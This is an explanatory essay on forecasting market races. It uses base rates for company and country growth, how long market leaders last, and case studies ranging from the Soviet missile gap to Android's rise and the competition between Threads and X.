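The Good Judgment Project, a research group led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events around the world. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a short training course that taught them, among other things, to look for comparison classes, also called reference classes.

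The project measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each forecast, it adds up the squared errors over all the possible outcomes:

Brier score = sum of (probability given − what happened)²

Here "what happened" is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. The researchers then average the scores. With two outcomes, a perfect forecast scores 0, a 50% forecast always scores 0.5, and a forecast that is certain of the wrong outcome scores 2.

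In the invented race, a forecaster who trusted the random-walk model would give the follower a 91% chance of leading after two years. This forecast would score 0.02 if the follower led and 1.66 if it did not. If the true chance were 70%, a forecaster who said 91% would score 0.51 on average, slightly worse than one who said 50%. A forecaster who said 70% would average 0.42.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) found that training improved accuracy over the first two years of the tournament. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) covered all four years. The training took less than an hour, and trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the control group's. That improvement would reduce a score of 0.40 to between 0.36 and 0.38.

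Because the assignment was random, the improvement is good evidence that the course worked. But the course also taught people to average several estimates, update their forecasts, use statistical models and review their mistakes, so the improvement doesn't measure how much base rates contributed. Chang and colleagues called for further research on which parts helped most. That would require giving different groups different parts of the course, including one group that learned only about comparison classes.

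## How long fast growth and market leads have lasted

A comparison class helps a forecaster only if someone has counted what happened to its members. Researchers have done this for the growth of companies and countries, and for how long market leaders stay in front. Fast sales growth continues somewhat more often than it would by chance. In a study of Japanese manufacturing, fewer than a quarter of market leaders lost first place to the runner-up within ten years. In personal-computing markets, however, leadership changed often.

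### Streaks of fast growth

Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, studied companies on the main US stock exchanges from 1951 to 1998, about 2,900 in an average year. They counted how many grew faster than the median for several years in a row. If growth were pure luck, half would beat the median in one year, a quarter for two years in a row, and about one in a thousand for ten.

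| Years in a row above the median | Luck alone | Sales, all companies | Sales, technology and drug companies | Profit, all companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 51.6% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 16.9% | 19.1% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 6.3% | 8.5% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Five-year streaks of above-median sales growth were about twice as common as expected by chance, and ten-year streaks were about nine times as common. But only 11 of the 1,265 companies that survived for ten years beat the median in all ten. Streaks of above-median profit growth were about as common as expected by chance.

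Chan and colleagues suggest that sales and profit differ because a company can keep its sales rising by opening stores, entering new markets or cutting prices, but these steps often reduce its profit margin. Sales figures are the relevant ones for a race measured by revenue. Still, a follower that grows by charging low prices needs investors who will keep funding that growth.

A streak of above-median sales growth helps to predict the next year's growth. After three such years, 59% of companies beat the median again the following year, and after five years 63% did. For profit, the figures were 48% and 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

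These counts leave out companies that disappeared along the way, which probably did worse than the survivors. Chan and colleagues compared companies that lasted ten years with companies that disappeared between the sixth and tenth years. Of those that lasted, 6.6% had a five-year sales streak, compared with 4.5% of those that disappeared. Counting only survivors therefore makes sales growth look more persistent than it is, but doesn't explain all of the persistence, since both figures are above the 3.1% expected by chance.

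The study also measures growth per share, which is what matters to an investor. A company that doubled both its sales and its number of shares would therefore show no growth. Because young companies often issue shares to pay for expansion, streaks of growth in total revenue may have been more common than the table suggests.

### Growth and company size

A follower that needs to double its size relative to the leader has to do more than outgrow the median company. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) gives the full range of sales growth for the world's 1,000 most valuable public companies in each year from 1950 to 2015. Over three years, the median company's sales grew by 5.4% a year after inflation, and 23% of companies had falling sales.

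The table shows how many companies averaged more than 45% growth a year, after inflation, depending on their sales at the start.

| Starting sales | Over 1 year | Over 3 years | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $325 million | 15.1% | 11.3% | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| $325–700 million | 6.7% | 2.9% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| $700 million–1.25 billion | 6.1% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| $4.5–7 billion | 3.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
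| Over $25 billion | 1.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The follower in the invented race has sales of $600 million a year, half the leader's. To catch up in two years, its sales must grow about 41% a year relative to the leader's. If the leader grows by 7% a year, roughly the median for a company its size, the follower must grow by about 51% a year. Based on the second row of the table, probably fewer than one company in 20 would grow that fast.

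This base rate ignores what makes the follower unusual. If the leader's revenue was flat over the past six months, the follower's grew by more than 80%, and few companies of its size have grown that fast. A better comparison would use only companies that had just grown as fast, but that sample would be much smaller.

Mauboussin and colleagues also measured how much of one period's growth carries over into the next. The correlation between sales growth in one year and the next was 0.30. With a correlation of this size, a reasonable forecast keeps 30% of whatever is unusual about the latest year:

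growth next year = typical growth + 0.30 × (growth this year − typical growth)

If typical growth is 6% and a company has just grown by 40%, the forecast is about 16%. Typical growth cancels out between two similar companies, so a follower that grew 40 percentage points faster than the leader this year would grow 12 points faster next year.

Some differences in growth last longer than this formula implies. If 70% of any unusual growth vanished every year, the correlation between growth in one five-year period and the next would be only about 0.08, but it was actually 0.19. Company size may explain part of the difference, because smaller companies tend to keep growing faster, but some companies probably have advantages that last for years.

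Good single-number forecasts of company growth should vary less than actual growth does, because they leave out luck. Mauboussin and colleagues warn that analysts' forecasts cover too narrow a range. In 2016, analysts' three-year growth forecasts for about 1,000 large companies had a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points, compared with 18.7 for actual growth rates since 1950. But a forecaster who knew only each company's past growth would make forecasts with a standard deviation of about three points. By that measure, the analysts' forecasts varied too much, unless the analysts had a lot of other useful information.

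### Growth of countries

We might expect growth to be more persistent in countries than in companies, because countries can't go bankrupt and vanish from the data, and their growth depends on things that change slowly, such as institutions and education. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, tested this with growth in output per person between 1950 and 2010, for 66 countries in the earliest decades and 142 in the latest.

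*Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), by Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers, found that the correlation between a country's growth in one decade and the next ranged from 0.24 to 0.36, so growth in one decade accounted for only 6% to 13% of the variation between countries in the next. The correlation between growth in the 1970s and growth in the 2000s was −0.02. Pritchett and Summers had found similarly weak correlations, of 0.1 to 0.3, in *Good Policy or Good Luck?* (1993), which they wrote with Bill Easterly and Michael Kremer.

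Pritchett and Summers estimate that about 30% of a difference in growth rates persists into the following decade. Suppose a country has two-thirds of a richer country's output per person and has been growing four percentage points a year faster. If that trend continued, it would catch up in about ten years. If only 30% of the difference in growth persisted, it would reach about 75% of the richer country's level by then.

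That calculation describes the average of many countries, but Pritchett and Summers found that individual countries' slowdowns were more likely to be sudden and large than gradual and small. Fast-growing countries were also more likely to suffer an abrupt drop in growth than to speed up again.

China was an exception. Its growth accelerated in the 1980s and again in the 1990s, and by 2014 it had been unusually fast for 35 years. A forecast made in 1990 using the average rate of fading would have badly underestimated China's growth, and extending the trend would have been much more accurate. Even in 2014, Pritchett and Summers did not think a sharp slowdown was inevitable, but they argued that forecasters should consider a much wider range of outcomes.

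### A benchmark for market leaders

How often a leader loses its place depends on the size of its lead as well as on growth rates. Economists have long disagreed about whether leaders last. Followers of the business historian Alfred Chandler expect strong companies to stay strong, while followers of the economist Joseph Schumpeter expect newcomers with better products to replace them.

Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, pointed out that neither side in the debate over whether market leadership persists had defined "a long time", so both could count a company's 20-year lead as evidence. Sutton's benchmark was a race in which the gap follows a random walk without drift, so neither the leader nor the follower has a built-in advantage.

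He tested it on yearly market shares in 45 narrowly defined Japanese industries, such as beer, margarine and photocopiers, with at least 23 years of data per industry between 1974 and 1999. He chose Japan partly because mergers were rare there. In countries where companies often buy one another, a change of leader may have little to do with sales growth.

Large companies' market shares moved by more percentage points than small companies' did, but by less in proportion to their size. The typical yearly change rose with the square root of the share, so a company with 40% of the market had changes about twice as large as a company with 10%. Sutton's explanation is that larger companies sell more products, and the good and bad luck of individual products partly cancels out.

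This pattern makes the benchmark easy to calculate, because the square root of a company's share moves by about the same amount each year whatever the company's size. Suppose the leader has 36% of a market and the follower 25%:

1. The square roots are 6 and 5, so the gap on this scale is 1.
2. Suppose each square root has a typical yearly change of 0.2. The leader's share then typically moves by 2.4 percentage points a year and the follower's by 2.
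3. In most of the industries, the two companies' changes were almost unrelated. Their variances add up, and the gap has a typical yearly change of 0.2 × √2, or about 0.28.
4. After *T* years, the gap's total random movement has a standard deviation of 0.28 × √*T*.
5. Once the follower has drawn level, it is equally likely to end up ahead or behind. The chance that it draws level at some point is therefore twice the chance that it is ahead at the end.

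In symbols, where *G* is today's gap, *s* is its typical yearly change and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*:

chance that the follower draws level within *T* years ≈ 2 × Φ(−*G* / (*s*√*T*))

For this pair of companies, the chance that the leader has been overtaken is almost zero after one year, 11% after five years, 26% after ten and 43% after 20. A leader with no advantage except its existing lead would probably still be ahead after 20 years. Sutton traces this idea to the mathematician William Feller, who observed that random walks take surprisingly long to cross a given level.

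The same formula applies to the log gap in the invented race. With no drift, the follower would have about a 16% chance of drawing level at some point in the next two years and an 8% chance of being ahead at the end of them. Including the full estimated drift raised the chance of being ahead at the end to 91%.

### What happened in the 45 industries

Sutton tested whether changes in the gap between the top two companies tended to continue from one year to the next, and found no significant evidence that they did. In these industries, a follower that had gained ground on the leader was about as likely to lose ground the next year as to gain more. He considers such tests weak, so he could have missed a small tendency.

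This result is compatible with the sales streaks that Chan and colleagues found, because the two results measure different things. Chan and colleagues compared each company with the median of all companies, so a company could have a long streak because its whole industry was booming, without gaining on its closest rival. Persistent sales growth is therefore weak evidence that one rival will keep gaining on another.

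Sutton then took the two largest companies in each industry in the fifth year of his data and recorded when the smaller first overtook the larger. He got the benchmark figures from simulations that used the actual yearly changes in each industry.

| Years later | Industries in which the runner-up had passed the leader | Benchmark | 95% range for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.6 | 0.2–6.0 |
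| 5 | 9 | 8.2 | 3.7–11.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.1 | 7.1–16.4 |
| 15 | 11 | 14.7 | 9.4–18.9 |

Leaders lost their places slightly faster than the benchmark predicted at first, and more slowly later. The differences in this table are small enough that they could be due to chance. Sutton repeated the exercise from four starting dates, and for two of them the leader changed significantly less often than the benchmark predicted. Counting overtakings by any company, not only the original runner-up, gave similar results.

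Another test is more relevant to the idea that whoever gets ahead will stay ahead. Sutton took the 18 industries in which the top two companies had swapped places early enough to leave some data afterwards, and split the remaining years in half. If the gap between the two companies followed a random walk starting from level, there would be a 50% chance of them swapping again in the second half, so he expected this to happen in nine industries. It happened in only five. A result this low would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

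In the published version of the study, Sutton (2007) concludes that leaders in at least some industries stay ahead longer than the benchmark predicts. This is some evidence that overtaking the leader matters, although the new leader may simply have been the stronger company already.

Market shares were much more stable in some industries than in others. Margarine makers constantly launched new varieties, but rivals immediately copied every success, and market shares hardly changed. In the cash register industry, products changed from electromechanical machines to computer networks, and market shares swung widely as one company after another gained a technical advantage.

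In photocopiers, the company in third place in 1974 gradually caught up with the leader, and the two then shared first place for about 15 years. Extending the third-place company's early gains would have predicted that it would catch up, but not that the two would then share the lead.

Even industry experts would have struggled to predict which events would matter. In the late 1970s, Japanese brewers competed by introducing new bottles and cans, which had little effect on their market shares. In the 1980s, Asahi, then the fourth-largest brewer, launched Asahi Dry. Its rivals were slow to respond, and Asahi rose to second place. Kirin, the market leader, eventually launched its own dry beer, but Asahi's outsold it throughout the following decade.

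Because the causes varied so much, Sutton warns that any average depends heavily on which industries a researcher happens to include.

### Pioneers and famous brands

In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47% of pioneers, the first companies to enter a market, had failed and only 11% led their category at the time of the study. The companies that led while a market was first growing did much better in the long run, although they entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

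Earlier research had made pioneers look more successful, partly because it identified them by asking managers of existing companies whether their business had been a pioneer. That method misses pioneers that have closed, and managers of a successful latecomer may remember it as the first. Golder and Tellis instead used documents from when each market began.

The definition of a market also affects the count. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant to the copier market, but someone who counts plain-paper copiers as a separate market would call Xerox the pioneer. Under a narrow definition, more companies count as pioneers and leaders, and a company that displaced a rival can count as the founder of a new market instead.

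*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* reports that, across 36 product categories, pioneers had smaller market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology. Pioneers did better where customers cared more about variety than quality. The results were similar for how long market leaders kept their lead.

The longest record comes from consumer brands. According to an often-repeated list, 19 of 25 leading American brands from 1923 were still first in 1983. Peter Golder went back to the original records for a 2000 study of about 100 categories and found that fewer than a quarter of the 1923 leaders still led in 1997. The earlier list covered only a selection of the categories, which made leadership look far more durable than it was.

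### Personal computing

Software leaders seem likely to become entrenched, because people want the program their colleagues use. In *Does Quality Win?* (2009), Tellis, Yin and Niraj tested whether this protects a leader from a better rival by tracking market shares and product quality in 19 high-tech categories, mostly personal-computer products and services.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Quality Drives the Rise and Fall of High-Tech Products* assessed quality using reviews in four leading computer magazines. The measure combined features that customers valued, such as reliability, performance and convenience.

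In an article on 19 high-tech markets, Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2014) report that market leadership changed often, usually soon after a different product became the best. Better entrants came to dominate within three to five years of entering. A large user base did attract more users, but on the whole this strengthened the effect of quality, because once a better product began to attract users, its growing popularity attracted more.

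These results support the critics of lock-in theory. They also suggest that a forecaster should look for a change in quality before a change in market share. The follower's recent gains are more likely to continue if its product is already better than if they come from a temporary discount.

Ratchford (2009), in *Quality May Not Win*, calls the evidence compelling that better software generally wins after a short lag. He also notes a large body of theory in which network effects keep better products out. A study of products that reached the market and got reviews leaves out those that never attracted enough users or investors to be noticed. Reviewers may also favour a program for its popularity, for example because it can open everyone else's files, which would make quality and popularity hard to separate.

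### The chance of a new leader

The table shows how often the original leader had lost first place after different periods. A dash means there is no comparable rate for that period.

| Market | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 Japanese manufacturing industries | 9% | 20% | 22% | 24% after 15 years |
| Random-walk benchmark for those industries | 6% | 18% | 27% | 33% after 15 years |
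| Leading US consumer brands of 1923 | – | – | – | More than 75% after 74 years |
| Pioneers in 50 product categories | – | – | – | 89% not leading when studied |
| 19 high-tech markets | – | Better entrants dominant within 3–5 years | – | – |

The Japanese figures show that a forecaster can't estimate a ten-year rate by compounding a one-year rate. If 9% of leaders lost the lead every year, about 61% would have done so within ten years, but only 22% did. The yearly risk falls because some runners-up start very close behind and pass the leader almost at once, so the leaders that survive the first few years tend to be those with larger leads.

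The sample is also small. Ten changes of leader in 45 industries are compatible with a true ten-year rate of about 11% to 37%. The count includes leaders that lost first place and later regained it, so the chance that a different company is in front exactly ten years later could be lower.

The consumer brands fit this pattern fairly well. If about 23% of leaders kept their places for 74 years at a constant risk, about 18% of the remaining leaders would have lost their places each decade. The actual risk probably varied a lot over a period that included the Depression, a world war and the arrival of television.

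None of these rates accounts for how close the follower is. A runner-up with 95% of the leader's sales has a far better chance of taking the lead than one with half, but the average includes both. With enough data, a forecaster would count only races with a similar gap. Among 45 industries, there might be only five or ten, so Sutton's formula is a more useful way to adjust the rate for the gap.

### Choosing a reference class for software and AI

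The best data on market leaders come from Japanese manufacturing, where leaders were probably safer than they are in software. A beer company needs breweries and shelf space to grow, whereas a software company can serve many more customers within weeks. Sutton could also only include industries with long, consistent records, which excludes markets that were new or changing too quickly to define. No new entrant passed the leader in any of his 45 industries, but strong entrants in personal computing often did so within a few years.

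In Sutton's formula, the chance of a new leader depends on the gap in market share divided by the typical yearly change and by the square root of the time. If market shares in a software industry moved three times as much each year as in a Japanese industry with the same gap, a new leader would become equally likely in a ninth of the time, so the ten-year rate of 22% would apply after just over a year. This assumes that the faster movements are still random and that neither company has a lasting advantage.

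In *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) compared growth in a broad reference class with growth in a narrower one, software companies. US public companies with $2 billion to $5 billion in sales grew by an average of 6.9% a year before inflation over five years, with a standard deviation of 11.1 percentage points. Software companies alone averaged 5.4%, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points. The full sample had 19,264 observations and the software group only 350, many of them from the same companies in overlapping years.

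They argue that narrowing the sample can't help a company with an extraordinary forecast, since any record-breaking software company is already in the full sample. A narrower sample can't raise the record, but it can change the probability of fast growth. If growth rates followed a normal distribution, growth above 30% a year would be more than twice as common among software companies as among all companies. Real growth rates have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

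Most of the 25 fastest five-year growth records in this size group came mainly from mergers and acquisitions. For example, AOL's sales grew by 103% a year between 1997 and 2001 because it merged with Time Warner, whose sales were more than five times as large. A merger can suddenly change which company leads, and neither company's earlier sales trend would predict it.

Base rates change over time. For companies of this size, average five-year growth after inflation was 7.5% a year for periods that began in the 1960s, but 2.4% for those that began in the 2010s. In *The Impact of Intangibles on Base Rates*, Mauboussin and Callahan describe how an earlier base rate had made an analyst's forecast for Amazon look too optimistic for such a large company. By 2021 Amazon was on course to beat that forecast by more than 11 percentage points a year.

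Mauboussin and Callahan think companies that rely on software, research and brands grow faster on average than those that rely on factories, and that their growth varies more. AI companies resemble the first group, but they also need expensive data centres, which take time to build. No US public company of similar size has grown as fast as OpenAI has projected for itself. But AI products have spread unusually quickly, so a forecaster has reason to allow for growth beyond the historical range.

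Personal computing is probably the closest precedent for changes of leader in AI, because products in both fields improve quickly and customers can compare them. The comparison is closer where switching is easy, as it is for a programmer who can send the same request to another company's model by changing a few lines of code. A business that has built its records, staff training and security checks around one supplier has more reason to stay, even when a rival's product becomes better.

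## Past races that were forecast early

Following a single race from the first prediction to the outcome helps show why a forecast works or fails, which a count of leader changes doesn't explain. The forecasts in these five cases were based on very different things.

| Race | Date of forecasts | Main basis | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet and US long-range missiles | 1957–1961 | Secret intelligence and assumptions about Soviet aims | Four launches at first |
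| Phone operating systems | 2010–2011 | Recent sales, then a business deal | About two years of Android sales |
| Facebook's survival | 2014 | A model of how diseases spread | About ten years of web searches |
| Threads against Twitter | 2023 | Pure extrapolation | A few days or weeks |
| Women's running times against men's | 1992 and 2004 | Pure extrapolation | Decades of races |

Most of these cases are famous because a forecast failed, so they aren't a random sample. Suppose 100 of 1,000 forecasts fail, and people later retell half of the failures but only one in 50 of the successes. They will retell 50 failures and 18 successes, so about three-quarters of the well-known forecasts will be failures, although the true failure rate is 10%. These five cases can show how forecasts go wrong and can disprove a rule that allows no exceptions, but they can't be used to estimate how often forecasts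 fail.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched the first satellite in October. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, and called the difference the missile gap.

In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), US intelligence agencies based their forecast on only four launches from a new test range, two of which had put satellites into orbit. They had no direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing to produce the ICBM in quantity. They expected up to ten prototypes to be ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and thought the Soviets could have 100 missiles about a year later and 500 within two or three years.

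The analysts acknowledged choosing the figure of 500 arbitrarily, to check whether the Soviet economy could support such a programme. They concluded that it could, but had no evidence that the Soviets planned one.

In a chapter of Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the number to an earlier scare about bombers. American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers at a Moscow air show in 1955. Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed, that the factory would speed up with practice, and that a second factory would open. Officials soon predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 bombers within four or five years.

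CIA economists then studied the numbers on the bombers' tails. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was therefore probably building planes in batches of five rather than ten, which halved the estimated output. Kaplan writes that when the bomber forecast collapsed, Air Force intelligence predicted 500 missiles instead of 500 bombers.

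The table compares later forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers with the numbers that the CIA eventually established.

| Date | Joint forecast, February 1960 | Air Force, February 1960 | Joint forecast, June 1961 | Joint forecast, September 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 10–25 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | – | 38 |
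| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

The September 1961 figure in the second row is an estimate for the time of writing, not for mid-year.

The agencies had no series of past launcher counts to extend for these forecasts. The U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which contains the February 1960 figures, calls the judgement of Soviet goals the critical feature of the forecast. The analysts worked out how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy American bomber bases and missile sites, then judged how far Soviet leaders would go towards that number. The Air Force expected more missiles because it thought the Soviets wanted decisive superiority.

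Another 1960 estimate, the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, shows how weak the evidence still was. An exhaustive search had not established a production rate or identified any launch site apart from the test range. The analysts believed that mass production had begun because enough time had passed since the first tests, most of the tests had gone well, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had said so.

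Some evidence suggested that the Soviet missile programme was small. In November 1958 a panel of outside advisers had expected 20 to 30 more test flights by July 1959, but by August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviets were not rushing, but still thought they could have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. The lack of visible launch sites was also easy to explain, because American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union.

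The agencies also had their own interests. A large Soviet force would have justified a large budget for the US Air Force, which consistently gave the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. According to Kaplan, few people in the CIA or Air Force took the low figures seriously, partly because of this rivalry. But the Army and Navy's June 1961 estimate of "a few" Soviet launchers was right, so knowing a forecaster's motives was not enough to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

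Better information about the present ended the dispute. As late as September 1961, estimates of the Soviet force in mid-1961 ranged from a few launchers to 125, according to a memo published by the U.S. State Department. But the United States had been photographing the Soviet Union by satellite since August 1960, and the first successful mission had produced more usable pictures than all 24 spy-plane flights over the country. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, also told the CIA and the British that Khrushchev was bluffing.

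The agencies then made a much better forecast. In the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, dated September 1961, they counted the launch complexes that the Soviets were probably building:

1. At the high end, the Soviets already had 25 launchers. They were building eight complexes of eight launchers each and would start four more by the end of the year. That makes 25 + 12 × 8 = 121, or about 125.
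2. At the low end, they had ten launchers, were building six complexes and would start two more. That makes 10 + 8 × 8 = 74, or about 75.

The Soviets actually had 91 launchers in mid-1963. Extrapolating from the true launcher counts would have given a poor forecast, because the Soviets had four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961. The analysts expected growth because they had seen construction sites and knew roughly how long each would take to finish.

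The earlier forecasts failed mainly because successful launches were a poor measure of how many missiles the Soviets would deploy. The first Soviet ICBM flew well but was impractical as a weapon, partly because it could not hold its fuel for long. The agencies later inferred that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better model.

According to Bird and Bird, the United States was ahead by 1961 and probably as early as 1959. Fear of falling behind after the launches of 1957 led the US government to start or speed up about a dozen programmes for long-range attack, which may have widened its lead.

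### Android, Symbian and Windows Phone

In 2009 Nokia's phones made Symbian the most common smartphone operating system, with almost half the market. Android, which Google gave to phone makers for free, had been on sale for about a year. In September 2010 the market research firm Gartner (2010) forecast sales up to 2014, and it later published the actual figures (Gartner, 2015).

| System | Share in 2009 | Share in 2014, forecast | Share in 2014, actual |
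|---|---|---|---|
| Symbian | 46.9% | 30.2% | At most 0.5% |
| BlackBerry | 19.9% | 11.7% | 0.6% |
| Apple's iOS | 14.4% | 14.9% | 15.4% |
| Windows | 8.7% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Android | 3.9% | 29.6% | 80.7% |

Gartner was almost exactly right about Apple and nearly right about Windows, but it expected Android's growth to slow far too soon. It had made a similar mistake a year earlier, when it predicted that Android would take second place almost two years later than it now expected.

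A simple extrapolation would have predicted Android's 2014 share much better than Gartner's forecast of 29.6%. Gartner expected the share to rise from 3.9% in 2009 to 17.7% in 2010, a gain of 13.8 percentage points. Adding 13.8 points every year gives 73% in 2014, which is far closer to the actual figure. The result depends on the scale, because multiplying the share by the same factor every year would give Android more than the whole market by 2012.

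The crossing date can also be estimated from Gartner's figures. The log gap between Symbian and Android shrank from 2.49 in 2009 to an expected 0.82 in 2010. At that rate, 1.67 a year, it would reach zero about six months after the middle of 2010. According to Canalys, Android passed Symbian in the last quarter of 2010. Nobody could have been sure of this at the time, because two data points can't show how reliable a trend is, but the change was much larger than ordinary fluctuations in sales.

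One journalist, Weintraub (2010), argued for following the trend in *The pros weigh in* and called Gartner and its rival IDC too conservative. He expected Android to double its share and pass Symbian by the end of 2012. He thought the growth would last because Android was still entering new countries, many phone makers had adopted it, and Symbian's users hardly browsed the web. Even this forecast was too cautious, as Android had 78.5% of the market in 2013.

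Analysts raised their forecasts in 2011 but still expected Android to level off. Android had ended 2010 with 22.7% of the market, according to Engadget's *Gartner* (2011), five points more than Gartner had forecast with less than four months of the year left. *Android smartphone share to rise, prices to fall* (2011) reported that Gartner now predicted a share of 49.2% for 2012 and 48.8% for 2015.

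Part of the reason was that Gartner raised its forecast for Windows after Nokia announced in February 2011 that it would replace Symbian with Microsoft's Windows Phone. Gartner expected Windows to have nearly 20% of the smartphone market in 2015, according to eWeek's *Android to Command 49% Smartphone Market Share*. In its press release, Gartner attributed the increase solely to Microsoft's alliance with Nokia.

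Analysts may have reasoned that most of Nokia's customers would follow it to a new system. IDC in effect assumed this in the forecast reported in MSPoweruser's *IDC Expects Windows Phone To Be No.2 Smartphone OS By 2015*. It expected Symbian's share to fall from 20.9% in 2011 to 0.2% in 2015 and the Windows share to rise from 5.5% to 20.9%, so the two systems' combined share would fall only from 26.4% to 21.1%.

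Windows' share of smartphone sales fell from 2.5% in the first quarter of 2015 to 0.7% a year later (Gartner, 2016). A Gartner analyst explained that consumers remained attracted to rival ecosystems, meaning a phone system together with its apps and services (Gartner, 2015). Nokia could choose the software on its phones, but it could not make people buy the phones or persuade developers to write apps for them.

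IDC forecast a share of more than 20% for Windows, "assuming that Nokia's transition to Windows Phone goes smoothly" (Los Angeles Times, *Smartphone market up 55% in 2011*, 2011). A forecast with such a condition needs a probability for the condition. If IDC had given a smooth transition a 30% chance and expected a 3% share otherwise, its average forecast would have been about 8%.

The deal made the Windows forecasts much less accurate. Before it, Gartner predicted sales of 34.5 million Windows phones in 2014, close to the actual figure of 35.1 million. Windows' market share was lower than predicted only because the whole market grew to 1.24 billion phones instead of the 876 million Gartner expected. Because Windows sales were rising, unit sales alone would not have shown that the system was falling behind its competitors.

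### Facebook and the epidemic model

In January 2014 John Cannarella and Joshua Spechler, two doctoral students at Princeton, predicted that Facebook would lose 80% of its peak number of users between 2015 and 2017. They had no user counts, so their paper, *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics*, used the number of Google searches for "Facebook", which had begun to fall after 2012.

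Their forecast came from a causal model. They treated joining a social network as catching a disease and leaving it as recovering. In the usual model of an epidemic, patients recover on their own. Cannarella and Spechler assumed instead that users leave after contact with people who have already left:

change in users = β × users × (people yet to join) / *N* − ν × users × (former users) / *N*

Here *N* is the total number of people, β (beta) is the rate at which users attract others, and ν (nu) is the rate at which former users draw people away. Suppose *N* is 1,000 and ν is 0.5 a month. With 900 users and 10 former users, between four and five people leave each month. With 500 users and 400 former users, 100 people leave each month. Departures therefore start slowly and speed up as the growing number of former users draws more people away.

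Cannarella and Spechler first fitted the model to searches for Myspace, an earlier social network that had grown quickly and then collapsed. The fit was good, but the model can't describe a network that survives. In the model, people who leave never rejoin, and more people leave as long as some users and some former users remain. The number of users must therefore eventually approach zero, whatever the data. The searches for Facebook could affect only the predicted date of its collapse.

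Mike Develin and other data scientists at Facebook replied within days with *Debunking Princeton*. They applied the same kind of reasoning to Princeton, using measures such as web searches and academic papers that mentioned the university, and concluded that Princeton would have half its students by 2018 and none by 2021. They also used a decline in searches for "air" to project that the world would run out of air by 2060.

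Searches for Facebook can fall while its use rises, because people who use the phone app don't need to search for its name. Facebook had 1.23 billion monthly users at the end of 2013. The forecast loss of 80% would have left it with about 250 million, but by the end of 2017 it had 2.13 billion.

Causal models may still be useful for such forecasts, despite Facebook's reply. Also in 2014, the computer scientist Bruno Ribeiro studied daily user numbers for 22 membership websites, including both successes and failures. His model allowed a site either to sustain itself or to die out, and it classified Facebook as self-sustaining. Daily user numbers were a better measure than search data, and his reference class wasn't limited to one famous failure.

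### Threads and X

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched Threads on 5 July 2023 as a rival to Twitter (renamed X later that month). Threads had 100 million sign-ups within five days, then a record for an app. At that rate, it would have had 600 million within a month. Many commentators said it could displace Twitter.

Sign-ups were a poor measure of how many people would use Threads. Anyone with an Instagram account could join in a few taps, and a running total of sign-ups can't fall when people lose interest. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that Threads had 49.3 million daily users on Android phones on 7 July and 23.6 million a week later. Twitter had about 109 million on 7 July.

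That decline led to the opposite forecast, that Threads was already dying. If daily use had kept halving every week, only about 2.3 million people would have been using the Android app by 7 August. Similarweb estimated the actual number at 10.3 million. Use had fallen by almost 80% in a month, but the decline was slowing.

Both forecasts extrapolated from the effects of a launch as if they were a lasting trend. A launch attracts curious people all at once, and most of them soon leave. The number who stay is easier to estimate after that. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff in late July that the app had lost more than half of its users but he considered this normal. He had an interest in saying so, but he also had better data than outsiders.

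Threads then grew for more than two years. Meta could promote it to Instagram's users and added basic features that the first version lacked. Similarweb's later figures cover daily users on iPhones and Android phones.

| Date | Threads | X |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 115 million | 132 million |
| January 2026 | 142 million | 125 million |

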